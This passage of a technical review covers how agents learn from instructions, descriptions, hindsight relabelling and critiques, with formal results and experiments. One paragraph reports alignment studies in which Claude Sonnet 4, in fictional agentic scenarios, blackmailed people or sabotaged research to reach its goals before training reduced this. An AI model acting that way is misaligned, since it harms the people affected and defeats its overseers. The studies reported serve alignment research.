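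*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) had already separated these motives in a model that compares speakers who aim at true beliefs, good actions or both. It warns that a speaker can improve one decision by saying something false or of little wider use. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) uses the mushroom task to test language models as speakers. The human results suggest that a learner should reason about why someone gave an instruction but take descriptions more or less at face value.

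### Is it safe to assume that people are teaching?

A pragmatic listener can draw badly wrong conclusions if the person isn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this risk with demonstrations. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who only wants to get there is equally likely to take either, but a person who is teaching takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

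Suppose the person walks on the pavement, and the robot initially thought the grass was equally likely to be allowed or off limits. If the robot assumes the person is simply walking, it now puts the probability that the grass is off limits at two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

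Milli and Dragan prove that the mistake is worse in this direction. Write $U$ for the payoff that the human and the robot share. Its first letter is T for a human who is teaching and L for a literal one, and its second letter is T or L for the kind of human the robot assumes. Then

$$U_{TT} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LT}$$

The first inequality holds because a robot that assumes the human is teaching is the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, and the third because a literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So a teaching human paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human paired with a robot that assumes teaching.

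They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. In half the design, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they were told that someone else would learn from watching them. As the theorem predicts, treating point-scorers as teachers was worse than treating teachers as point-scorers. The literal robot identified the dangerous colours slightly more often when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant.

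One reason is that only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture reduced the teaching robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which would still have beaten the literal robot. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of human behaviour did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards. Some behaviour reveals the reward whatever the details of the model, so predicting it more accurately does not improve the inference, while a small error about ambiguous behaviour can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward.

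Sumers and colleagues respond by having the listener infer the speaker's intentions instead of assuming them, and this listener beat both listeners with a fixed horizon. Unlike in Milli and Dragan's results, the bolder fixed assumption ($H = 4$) did better than the cautious one, and the literal listener did worst. A likely reason is that a walker has their own reasons for choosing a path, whereas a guide speaking to a tourist is nearly always trying to help, and the listener is unsure only how far ahead the advice is meant to apply.

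The reply works less well outside the game. Menus gave the listener a complete list of what the guide could have said, which no listener has in ordinary conversation. Language models also seem poor at acting on what they infer about a speaker. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models worked with two speakers. All of them noticed that one was easier to follow, but this did not reliably change how they behaved. Some guessed confidently when a quick question would have given them the answer, and others asked unnecessary questions of the speaker they could have relied on.

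### Telling against showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared describing a rule with demonstrating it, in a game like the earlier one, with a person as the learner. Objects differed in colour, shape and fill, which gave eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. After every level, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say which kinds were good.

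The first experiment, with 416 people, varied how complicated the rule was. In the simplest version, the rule depended on one feature, such as blue being good. Harder versions combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Both groups found complicated rules harder, but learners who had only watched demonstrations struggled more and tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. For example, a learner who mostly sees the teacher collect triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

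In the second experiment, with 568 people, some of the teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours, shapes or fills. Those who wrote messages had to refer to particular objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common. A description therefore works only if the teacher and the learner can both perceive the features it mentions. Otherwise, the teacher has to refer to particular objects, which has the same weakness as an instruction.

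*Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study, found a different weakness in language. Many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only much later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Simulated teachers in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reproduced the main pattern, in which demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. Language was also more robust to teachers who were not very competent.

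All these teachers knew the rule because the game had shown it to them. People's own preferences may be harder to put into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as a prompt the person had written. The gap between the two methods largely reflected people's difficulty in turning their preferences into a prompt. It was largest among people whose choices showed Allais-type patterns, which conflict with the standard theory of how people weigh risks. People also often picked the less accurate method as the one that represented them better. So a long horizon favours a description only if the person can write a good one.

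### Agents that work alone for longer

A language-model agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work, and each step affects the next. Sumers and colleagues note that their theory would need a model of planning to cover such cases. They also suggest that instructions may still be better when a preference depends on the whole history of events.

Developers already run into the problem of agents taking instructions literally. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer gave the example of telling an agent to stop at time T. A good solution would add a parameter for the stopping time, but the instruction alone specifies only T. Another developer found himself "over explaining" things that seemed obvious to him, such as which programming language to use. More guidance can also hurt. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over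 Execution Trajectories* (2026) examines when human guidance starts to over-specify what a long-running agent does.

Many software projects now contain a file of standing guidance for agents, often called AGENTS.md. The agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) followed these files well and did more testing and exploring as a result, but they did not solve significantly more tasks. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that the value of guidance depends on how many steps the agent may take. When agents had only 50 steps, the most elaborate guidance did worse than simpler alternatives, and it needed a higher step limit to be useful. This pattern is tentative because the smaller limits had only one run each. Following advice uses up some of the agent's steps, and the mushroom formula does not account for this.

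*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to inferring a horizon. When a user corrects a coding agent, the system uses a language model to decide whether the correction applies to the current task, the project or all future work. It stores only the lasting corrections, each with its conditions and exceptions, and leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. Where possible, it also prepares a check to run on the agent's later work.

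In the main test, simulated users corrected agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. On one set of tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences every time without a memory, 81.5 per cent of the time with the best competing memory system and 39.2 per cent of the time with TellOnce. It did the tasks about equally well in each case.

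Getting a rule's scope right isn't always enough, because an agent can know what its user wants and still lose track of it during a long task. In a separate test on 19 tasks that Zhou and colleagues took from real coding sessions, agents complied with 55.0 per cent of preferences when they saw all the stored rules and 54.0 per cent when they saw only the relevant ones. Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when the system also attached conditions and checks to the relevant rules.

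Training offers a looser parallel to instructing and describing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it acts alone and could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

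In a further set of examples, which had no such scenarios, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the assistant gave a reasoned answer. This set worked as well as the best earlier set with about a 28th of the text, and it improved the model's behaviour more in a broader assessment. The result fits the idea that reasons transfer to new situations better than actions do. However, the examples with reasons still included the correct actions, and a model had written them under extra instructions that may have improved them in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on principles and demonstrations together seemed to work best.

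They also trained on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one test, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result with an OpenAI model. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI made little difference. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. They leave open how far describing good behaviour to a model during training will guide it when it works alone.

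## Can a description of what the agent did be reused as an instruction?

A teacher can describe what an agent did without judging it. Suppose someone asks a robot to walk to the kitchen, and the robot, which barely understands English, ends up in the bedroom. The teacher says, "You walked to the bedroom." The robot failed, but its path correctly follows a different instruction, "Walk to the bedroom." It can store that instruction with the path and train on the pair as if it had been given the instruction first. It will probably get a little better at finding kitchens too, since it has learned what "walk to" means.

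The teacher's sentence is an activity description, a neutral account of behaviour. It becomes a hindsight instruction when the training program treats it as the command the behaviour fulfilled. The teacher doesn't need to score the robot or know how to control it.

### Learning from descriptions alone

Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, turned this idea into a training protocol called ILIAD. In each episode, the agent receives a starting state $s_1$ and a request $d^\star$ and acts, producing a trajectory $\hat e$. The teacher then describes the trajectory in a sentence $\hat d$, and the agent updates its policy. The agent gets no scores or demonstrations. Only the researchers see the task's reward function, and they use it only for evaluation.

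The protocol assumes that people describe behaviour in the same language they use for requests. If users ask for rooms but the teacher says "You moved four metres north-east", the robot learns to follow sentences that no user will say. In symbols, $P_T(d \mid e)$, the probability that the teacher describes trajectory $e$ with the words $d$, should be close to the probability that $d$ was the request when a perfect agent produced $e$. Bayes' rule then gives the behaviour to aim for:

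$$P^\star(e \mid s_1, d) \propto P^\star(e \mid s_1)\,P_T(d \mid e)$$

The teacher's descriptions provide samples from $P_T(d \mid e)$. The agent also needs $P^\star(e \mid s_1)$, which is how often a perfect agent would take each path, averaged over everything people ask for. Suppose a direct path and a loop round the house both end in the bedroom, and the teacher describes both as "Walk to the bedroom". If a perfect agent takes the direct path nine times as often as the loop, the agent should take the direct path 90 per cent of the time when given that instruction. An agent that practised both paths equally often would learn to take the loop half the time.

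Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, ADEL, estimates this missing quantity during training. It runs as follows:

1. The program creates a policy $\pi_\theta$ with random parameters and an empty store of examples. It also has an exploratory policy $\pi_\omega$, which takes plausible paths without reading any request. For navigation, a plausible path is one that avoids collisions and doesn't go in circles.
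2. The agent receives a starting state and a request $d^\star$.
3. The agent draws a trajectory from a mixture of the two policies:

$$\tilde P(\cdot \mid s_1, d^\star) = \lambda\,P_{\pi_\omega}(\cdot \mid s_1) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\pi_\theta}(\cdot \mid s_1, d^\star)$$

4. The teacher describes the trajectory.
5. The program stores the pair $(\hat e, \hat d)$ and leaves out the original request.
6. The program adjusts $\theta$ to make the stored actions as probable as possible, given their descriptions, by maximising $\sum \log \pi_\theta(\hat a_s \mid s, \hat d)$ over every step of every stored trajectory.
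7. The program multiplies $\lambda$ by a number slightly below 1, so the exploratory policy gradually drops out, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the path to the bedroom has three actions, and the untrained policy gives each a probability of 25 per cent when the instruction is "Walk to the bedroom". The whole path then has a probability of about 1.6 per cent. If training raises each action's probability to 90 per cent, the path's probability rises to about 73 per cent.

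The robot could notice from the teacher's words that it had failed, because "bedroom" doesn't match "kitchen". ADEL doesn't use this mismatch. The request only influences which path the agent tries.

### Results on navigation and word editing

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the first, the agent moves through photographic models of real homes and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. In the second, it receives a word and a request such as "replace all n with c", and writes a regular expression, a pattern for finding and replacing text. It succeeds if the edited word is exactly right.

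The word-editing teacher knows nothing about regular expressions and sees only the words before and after the edit. The teacher looks at several edited words at once because a single edit can fit more than one description. A change from "embolden" to "emboldec" fits both "replace n with c" and "replace the last letter with c", but a change from "now" to "cow" fits only the first.

The researchers compared ADEL with imitation learning, where the teacher supplies the correct action in every state the agent visits, and with reinforcement learning from a score at the end of each episode. The table gives the success rate on test tasks and the number of teacher responses needed to reach a validation success rate of 30 per cent in navigation and 85 per cent in word editing.

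| What the teacher supplies | Navigation success | Word-editing success | Responses, navigation | Responses, word editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions (imitation) | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 | 118,000 |
| Descriptions (ADEL) | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 | 573,000 |
| Success or failure | 20.5% | 0.0% | not reached | not reached |
| Score for closeness to the goal | 11.3% | 0.0% | not reached | not reached |

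ADEL matched imitation on navigation and came within four percentage points of it on word editing, but it needed about five to nine times as many episodes. The agents that learned from scores never mastered the syntax of regular expressions.

Descriptions can save work for a teacher who can't program, because describing an edited word is much easier for them than writing a regular expression. But training a navigation agent from scratch this way would be impractical for a person, since giving 406,000 descriptions at ten seconds each would take over 1,100 hours.

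The teachers in these experiments were also programs. The researchers trained them on human-written requests for the same tasks, and the programs returned one of those requests whenever the agent's behaviour was nearly correct. The assumption of a shared language therefore held almost by design. It might hold less well for real people describing a robot's movements.

### How many descriptions does an agent need?

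*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies this question mathematically. In round $t$, the agent receives a context $s_t$, such as a floor plan, and an instruction $x_t$, and gives a response $y_t$, which could be a whole trajectory. The teacher then gives a hindsight instruction drawn from $P(X \mid y_t, s_t)$.

The agent's hidden reward is $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would have described the response in the words of the original instruction. Suppose the teacher would describe a certain path to the kitchen as "Walk to the kitchen" 60 per cent of the time and a path to the bedroom that way 1 per cent of the time. A robot that goes to the bedroom when asked for the kitchen then loses 0.59. Adding up these losses gives the agent's regret over $T$ rounds:

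$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)\Big)$$

Under this definition, no one has to write a reward function to measure success. But the definition also favours behaviour the teacher would describe in exactly the words of the instruction. A robot that was told to go to the kitchen and got there would still score badly if it passed a burst pipe on the way and the teacher described the pipe instead.

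Misra and colleagues prove that regret must grow with the number of possible responses, $K$, unless the responses have something in common. Their hard case has two instructions, A and B. The teacher labels one special response A with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$, and labels every other response A or B with equal probability. The agent should give the special response when the instruction is A and any other response when it is B. Each mistake adds $\sqrt{K/T}$ to the regret.

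With $K = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the special response gets the label A 60 per cent of the time. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 per cent takes on the order of 100 tries for each of the 100 responses, so the search takes about 10,000 rounds, which is all the agent has. Losing 0.1 in a large share of those rounds adds up to a loss of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which is 1,000 here. By the theorem, for any algorithm there is a case in which regret reaches at least $\sqrt{KT}/8$ with probability at least 9 per cent, and expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

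This is a serious obstacle for trajectories. A robot that chooses one of four directions 20 times has about 1.1 trillion possible paths, and it would need more than that many rounds before the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate guaranteed a small average loss.

The way out is to assume that a few features of a response determine how the teacher describes it:

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f^\star(x)^{\top} g^\star(y, s)$$

Here $g^\star$ turns a response into a list of $d$ numbers, and $f^\star$ does the same for a sentence. This is called a low-rank assumption because the full table of sentences and responses then has rank at most $d$. When one path is described as ending at a bed, the agent now learns about every path with the same features.

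Misra and colleagues' algorithm, LORIL, knows $g^\star$ and has to learn $f^\star$. In each round, it fits an estimate $\hat f_t$ to all the descriptions so far and chooses

$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\Big(\hat f_t(x_t)^{\top} g^\star(y, s_t) + b_t(y, s_t)\Big)$$

The bonus $b_t$ is large for responses whose features the agent has rarely tried, so the agent explores them. For a feature that occurs on its own, the bonus is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is about a tenth of its value after one. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows as $\sqrt{dT}$ for $d$ features and $T$ rounds, regardless of the number of possible paths. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 316.

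LORIL's regret was 12.3 per cent lower than the next-best method's on an invented task that satisfied the assumption, and 4.8 per cent lower on a task of picking the image that a sentence describes, where it did not hold. Both tests were small. Misra and colleagues leave open what to do when the agent doesn't know the right features, and how to search a trillion paths for the best one.

Nguyen and colleagues had earlier proved a more optimistic result for a version of ADEL, in which the number of training rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible actions. Their proof assumes that descriptions can distinguish all the actions. The hard case violates this assumption because two labels can't distinguish 100 responses. Their result also counts training rounds rather than single episodes, and each round involves a large, fresh batch of descriptions and a perfect fit to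 them.

### What a stored pair leaves out

In both of these protocols, the teacher watches the learner, but many robot datasets contain recordings that people captioned afterwards. Nair and colleagues told crowd workers to write "Open the left drawer" rather than "Opening the left drawer", so that each description was phrased as a command. If the robot reached for a marker and missed, the workers were to write a command to reach towards the marker, because the command had to be one the robot had fulfilled.

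For *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), people watched one- to two-second clips of a robot at play and answered "How do I go from start to finish?" *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022) starts from 80,000 recordings in which human operators steered a robot in response to a command. For 2,800 of them, other people later saw only the first and last frames and wrote new commands, so those recordings have commands from both before and after the behaviour.

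A learner that imitates such recordings treats both kinds alike. It maximises $\log \pi(a \mid s, u)$, where $u$ is the sentence, and the pair $(u, \tau)$ doesn't record which came first. The laws of probability don't reveal it either, because

$$P(u)\,P(\tau \mid u) = P(\tau)\,P(u \mid \tau)$$

The left side describes someone speaking and an agent then acting, while on the right side the agent acts first and someone then comments. Either process could produce the same collection of utterance-action pairs.

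The learner keeps the connection between words and behaviour, which it needs to follow instructions, but loses the person's judgement of that behaviour. Nothing in the bedroom pair shows that somebody wanted the kitchen. A complaint such as "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook" loses the most information, because the only command that the robot's behaviour fulfilled is "Charge in the kitchen". Training on that pair would make the robot better at charging in the kitchen when asked, but would teach it nothing about the owner's objection.

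The learner also loses descriptions that depend on its own behaviour. As an ADEL agent improves, its paths become more like the ones people ask for, and the descriptions it receives become more like people's requests. A test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how much this helps. When only the exploratory policy chose the trajectories, so that the descriptions never depended on what the learner could do, success on validation tasks fell from 88.0 to 55.7 per cent in word editing and from 32.0 to 29.4 per cent in navigation. With no exploratory policy, the agent failed completely on both tasks.

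The wording of a sentence may still hint at whether it was written before or after the action. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), which deals with driving data, points out that a label written afterwards can differ from a passenger's request in how specific it is, when it comes and what the speaker knew. Someone captioning a video knows which side street the car took, while the passenger may have said only "somewhere along here". A car trained on captions could therefore handle vague requests poorly.

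### Training on stored comments

A dataset can keep the judgement if it stores comments as feedback instead of turning them into instructions. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) does this in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent carries out missions such as "go to the red ball". The paper adapts the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a record of states, actions and desired returns, so that it can also read a feedback sentence at each step.

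A random policy produced the recordings, and a program added templated comments. When the agent walked into a wall, the comment explained why that was impossible (rule feedback). When the agent completed part of its mission, the comment congratulated it and named the part (task feedback). The researchers kept commands out of the comments so that the model could tell feedback from the mission.

Training on the comments generally improved performance in unfamiliar situations, such as finding a yellow box after training on yellow keys and green boxes. The comments helped whether they accompanied the mission or the desired return or replaced them. However, task feedback could lower performance when the agent also had the mission, and rule feedback tended to lower it in mazes when the agent had the desired return.

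McCallum and colleagues also tested agents with a meaningless placeholder in place of the comments. Most agents did well without comments, and supplying them during the test helped mainly when an agent was otherwise doing badly. The agents had therefore learned most of what they could use from the comments during training, as one expects of feedback. No person wrote the comments, and they responded to the random policy's actions rather than the learner's.

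Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared comments on the past ("hindsight") with advice for the future ("foresight") in four simulated environments. The hindsight comments are judgements, such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route", not descriptions reused as instructions. The foresight advice names a next step, such as using the pedal to open a recycling bin.

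To produce both, an imperfect agent acted while an expert program worked out what it would have done in the same state. The comment depended on whether the agent's last action matched the expert's, and the advice stated the expert's next action. GPT-4 then rewrote the templates in many different ways. Average scores over the four environments were:

| Language in the training data | Average score |
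|---|---|
| None | 37.95 |
| Comments and advice, one template each | 47.81 |
| Comments and advice, many wordings | 57.95 |

When comments and advice were each written from a single template, agents trained on both did better than agents trained on either alone in every game but one. In that game, the agent trained without language did surprisingly well. Agents trained on both also learned new tasks fastest from 5, 10 or 20 examples.

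The scores overstate what agents learned from the stored sentences. GPT-4 kept giving the agents language during the test, and it could use hints derived from the expert's actions. Agents did better the more often they received language. Without any language at test time, agents trained with it did about as well as those trained without it, and better in some environments. They also did about that well when the sentences were misleading. Most of the 20-point gain therefore seems to have depended on receiving language during the test that was informed by the expert's actions.

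### Letting models describe the failures

By 2025, researchers were using large language models to write hindsight instructions. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a model a text record of an agent's behaviour in the game Craftax and asking, "What instruction is this trajectory following?" The question is worded as if the agent had been given the instruction beforehand, but the model writes it afterwards. Agents trained on these instructions learned faster than those trained with earlier methods.

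A model may describe a path wrongly or in words that no user would choose, which breaks the assumption of a shared language. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, address both problems in a navigation task similar to ADEL's. Their agent first learns from an expert's corrections. A vision-language model then writes an instruction for the path the agent took, with one human-written instruction to show the style, and the agent trains on that pair too. The total loss is

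$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}$$

where $\lambda$ is no longer ADEL's mixing weight but a score for how well the sentence, and especially its landmarks, matches the images along the path. In unfamiliar buildings, the method raised success from 57.2 to 62.6 per cent. When every sentence counted fully, with $\lambda = 1$, success was only 58.6 per cent. On a second dataset, where routes were longer and instructions had almost four times as many words, the gain was about one point.

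*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the same idea to stored failures of language-model agents that use websites and software tools. For example, an agent told to find a supplier under a price cap might compare seven suppliers and pick one slightly above the cap. The run fails that instruction but would satisfy an instruction to compare seven suppliers. One model writes a goal that the run did meet, and a second model, from a different developer, must confirm the match. On new tasks, training with these examples beat training on successful runs alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

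Ding also tested training on the same failures with only a note that the attempt had failed. This gained less than one point over training on them unmarked, while relabelling them with a correct description of what the agent had achieved gained 12 to 18 points.

Failed runs may be more useful when the failure is explained. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) has a language model write lessons from past runs into a knowledge base. The model writes what went wrong if a run is labelled as a failure, and what to do if the same behaviour is relabelled as a success at another task. Relabelling improved success on every benchmark, but the system kept about a third of its runs as failures to avoid overconfidence.

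Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel failures while a robot is still training and also keep the original request. They start from a method in which the robot attempts an instruction several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, none beats the average and the robot learns nothing. A vision-language model therefore watches one failed attempt and writes a command for it, such as "put the tape in the bowl", or answers "Nothing" if the gripper never touched an object. It then scores all eight attempts against the new command. If only one fits, its score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the others are 0.4 below, so training can reinforce the attempt that fits.

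A real robot arm that at first could not put a green container in a bowl succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 160 practice attempts with relabelling, and 22 per cent without it. In simulation, a robot that was told to close a microwave kept going for a mug instead. Relabelling attached that behaviour to commands about the mug. Success at closing the microwave then rose from 0 to 94 per cent, and the robot no longer went for the mug when given that command. When the researchers shuffled the new commands between groups and kept the scores the same, success was 0 per cent, so the improvement depended on the commands matching the behaviour.

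Training the robot only to imitate the relabelled attempts, which is close to what ADEL does, produced 1.5 per cent success after 20 training steps, compared with 29.1 per cent for the full method and 22.8 per cent for training without relabelling. ADEL had hundreds of thousands of episodes, whereas this robot had made about 1,300 attempts. Relabelling also depends on varied failures, because a robot that grabs the same mug every time gives the model only one thing to describe.

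## How much more does a critique tell a learner than a score?

A hindsight instruction states what an agent did but not what was wrong with it. An agent that receives a score of 0 learns that it failed but not why. A critique can describe both what the agent did and what was wrong with it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe text as a middle option, more informative than a one-bit reward and easier to collect than a full demonstration. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how much more informative it is, under some strong assumptions.

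### Learning when the reward is hidden

In their model, the agent chooses an action $A_t$ in each round $t$ and receives text $O_t$. The action also earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees this reward, as in Misra and colleagues' theory of hindsight instructions. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is again the total reward it missed by not always taking the best action.

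The agent learns by keeping a set of hypotheses about its situation. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that determines which actions are good and which comments they would attract. For a film recommender, it might describe a user who enjoys recent fantasy films. Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of every action. It doesn't need to predict how the user will phrase a comment.

The learner needs a hypothesis verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that returns 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with comment $o$ on action $a$, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. A penalty of 0 doesn't mean the hypothesis is true. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, which can expose a fault in a program but can't prove there are none.

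In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads or tails and is told "match" or "miss". If it bets on heads and is told "match", the verifier gives a penalty of 1 to the hypothesis that the probability is 0, since such a coin could never land heads. The other two hypotheses remain possible.

If the agent bets on heads and hears "miss", all three hypotheses about the coin remain possible, because any of these coins can land tails. If the feedback is instead "miss—your guess was too optimistic; the coin seems tail-heavy", a good verifier can also penalise the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A score of 0 would have given the agent no more information than the bare "miss".

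### Measuring what the comments leave open

Suppose the agent has tried some actions and discarded every hypothesis that the comments contradict. Trying another action could still reveal something new about rewards if the remaining hypotheses predict different rewards for it, but not if they all predict the same one.

The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise the agent after it has heard the comments on all the earlier ones. A small value means that a few comments remove most of the agent's uncertainty about rewards. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is the equivalent measure for an agent that sees rewards. "Transfer" refers to the agent's use of comments to draw conclusions about rewards.

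In symbols, the agent can't yet tell $\eta$ from $\eta'$ after actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2$$

Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of comments on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ is true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis would get from those comments. The sum is therefore the extra penalty that $\eta$ would get if $\eta'$ were true. A new action $a$ could still surprise the agent if some such pair has $|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \epsilon$. The dimension of the hypothesis set $\mathcal{H}$, written $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell, \epsilon)$, is the length of the longest sequence of such actions for some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$.

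Xu and colleagues calculate how much more a critique tells a learner than a score does, for an agent that has to find a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps with $|\mathcal{S}|$ options for each step. The reward is 1 if the whole chain is right and 0 otherwise. With 10 options and 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible chains.

| Feedback on a wrong chain | Example | Dimension grows like | With 10 options and 5 steps |
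|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "Wrong" | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | $10^5$ |
| Position of the first error | "Step 3 is the first mistake" | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | "Step 3 should be 'divide by 2'" | $L$ | 5 |
| Full demonstration | All five correct steps | a constant | a constant |

"Wrong" rules out only the chain of steps the agent just tried. "Step 3 is the first mistake" also confirms that steps 1 and 2 are right, so the agent can search one step at a time. A correction gives the agent the right step, so it doesn't have to search for that step, and a demonstration gives it every step, so it doesn't have to search at all.

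The last column gives growth rates, not counts of trials, because the formulas leave out constant factors. It also overstates the practical gain, because Xu and colleagues' bound on regret depends on the square root of the dimension. Reducing the dimension from $10^5$ to 50, a factor of 2,000, reduces that part of the bound by a factor of only about 45.

The table compares language with the least informative score possible, which also favours language. In another of their examples, the agent guesses a string of zeros and ones and receives a comment on which digits are right. The dimension is 1, whereas with 20 digits, an agent with only a right/wrong reward faces over a million possible strings. But a row of 20 ticks and crosses would work as well as a sentence. The advantage comes from the detail in the feedback, and language is a convenient way for people to give detail.

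Xu and colleagues prove that discriminative comments are never harder to learn from than rewards. Comments are discriminative, roughly, if whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the comments on that action let the verifier tell them apart. Random text fails this condition, and its dimension, the measure of how hard it is to learn from, is infinite. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same measure to critiques in language-model training and also derives an exponential saving. *Feedback Descent* (2025) makes a different argument, that text can show which direction to move in. Under its assumptions, learning from text doesn't slow down as the number of things to adjust grows, while learning from scores alone slows down exponentially.

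### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, turns this into a way of acting. Each round has three steps:

1. The program keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, the agent finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis. Either the reward is high or the comment is likely to count against the hypothesis.

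In the coin game, tails is at least as good a bet as heads under all three hypotheses. So after a random first bet, the agent would bet on tails every time, without needing to know which coin it had.

If the assumptions hold, regret is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,\big(\log N\big)^{1/4}\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the verifier can detect. It appears only inside a logarithm, so the agent can afford to consider a great many. The average loss per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, which means that halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error of a suitable kind, $T^{3/4}$ improves to $\sqrt{T}$ and halving the loss takes only four times as many.

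This is an upper bound on regret, so some problems with a huge dimension are still easy. Suppose the owner of the charging robot always answers "Use the living-room socket". The robot never learns how much he would mind it charging in the study, so the dimension could be infinite, but the robot doesn't need to know. HELiX solves such a problem immediately because of its second step. Xu and colleagues leave open which measure would capture how hard these problems are.

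Nobody can list every hypothesis that language can express, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write three hypotheses and an action for each. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis. If an action scores highest under all three hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest single score.

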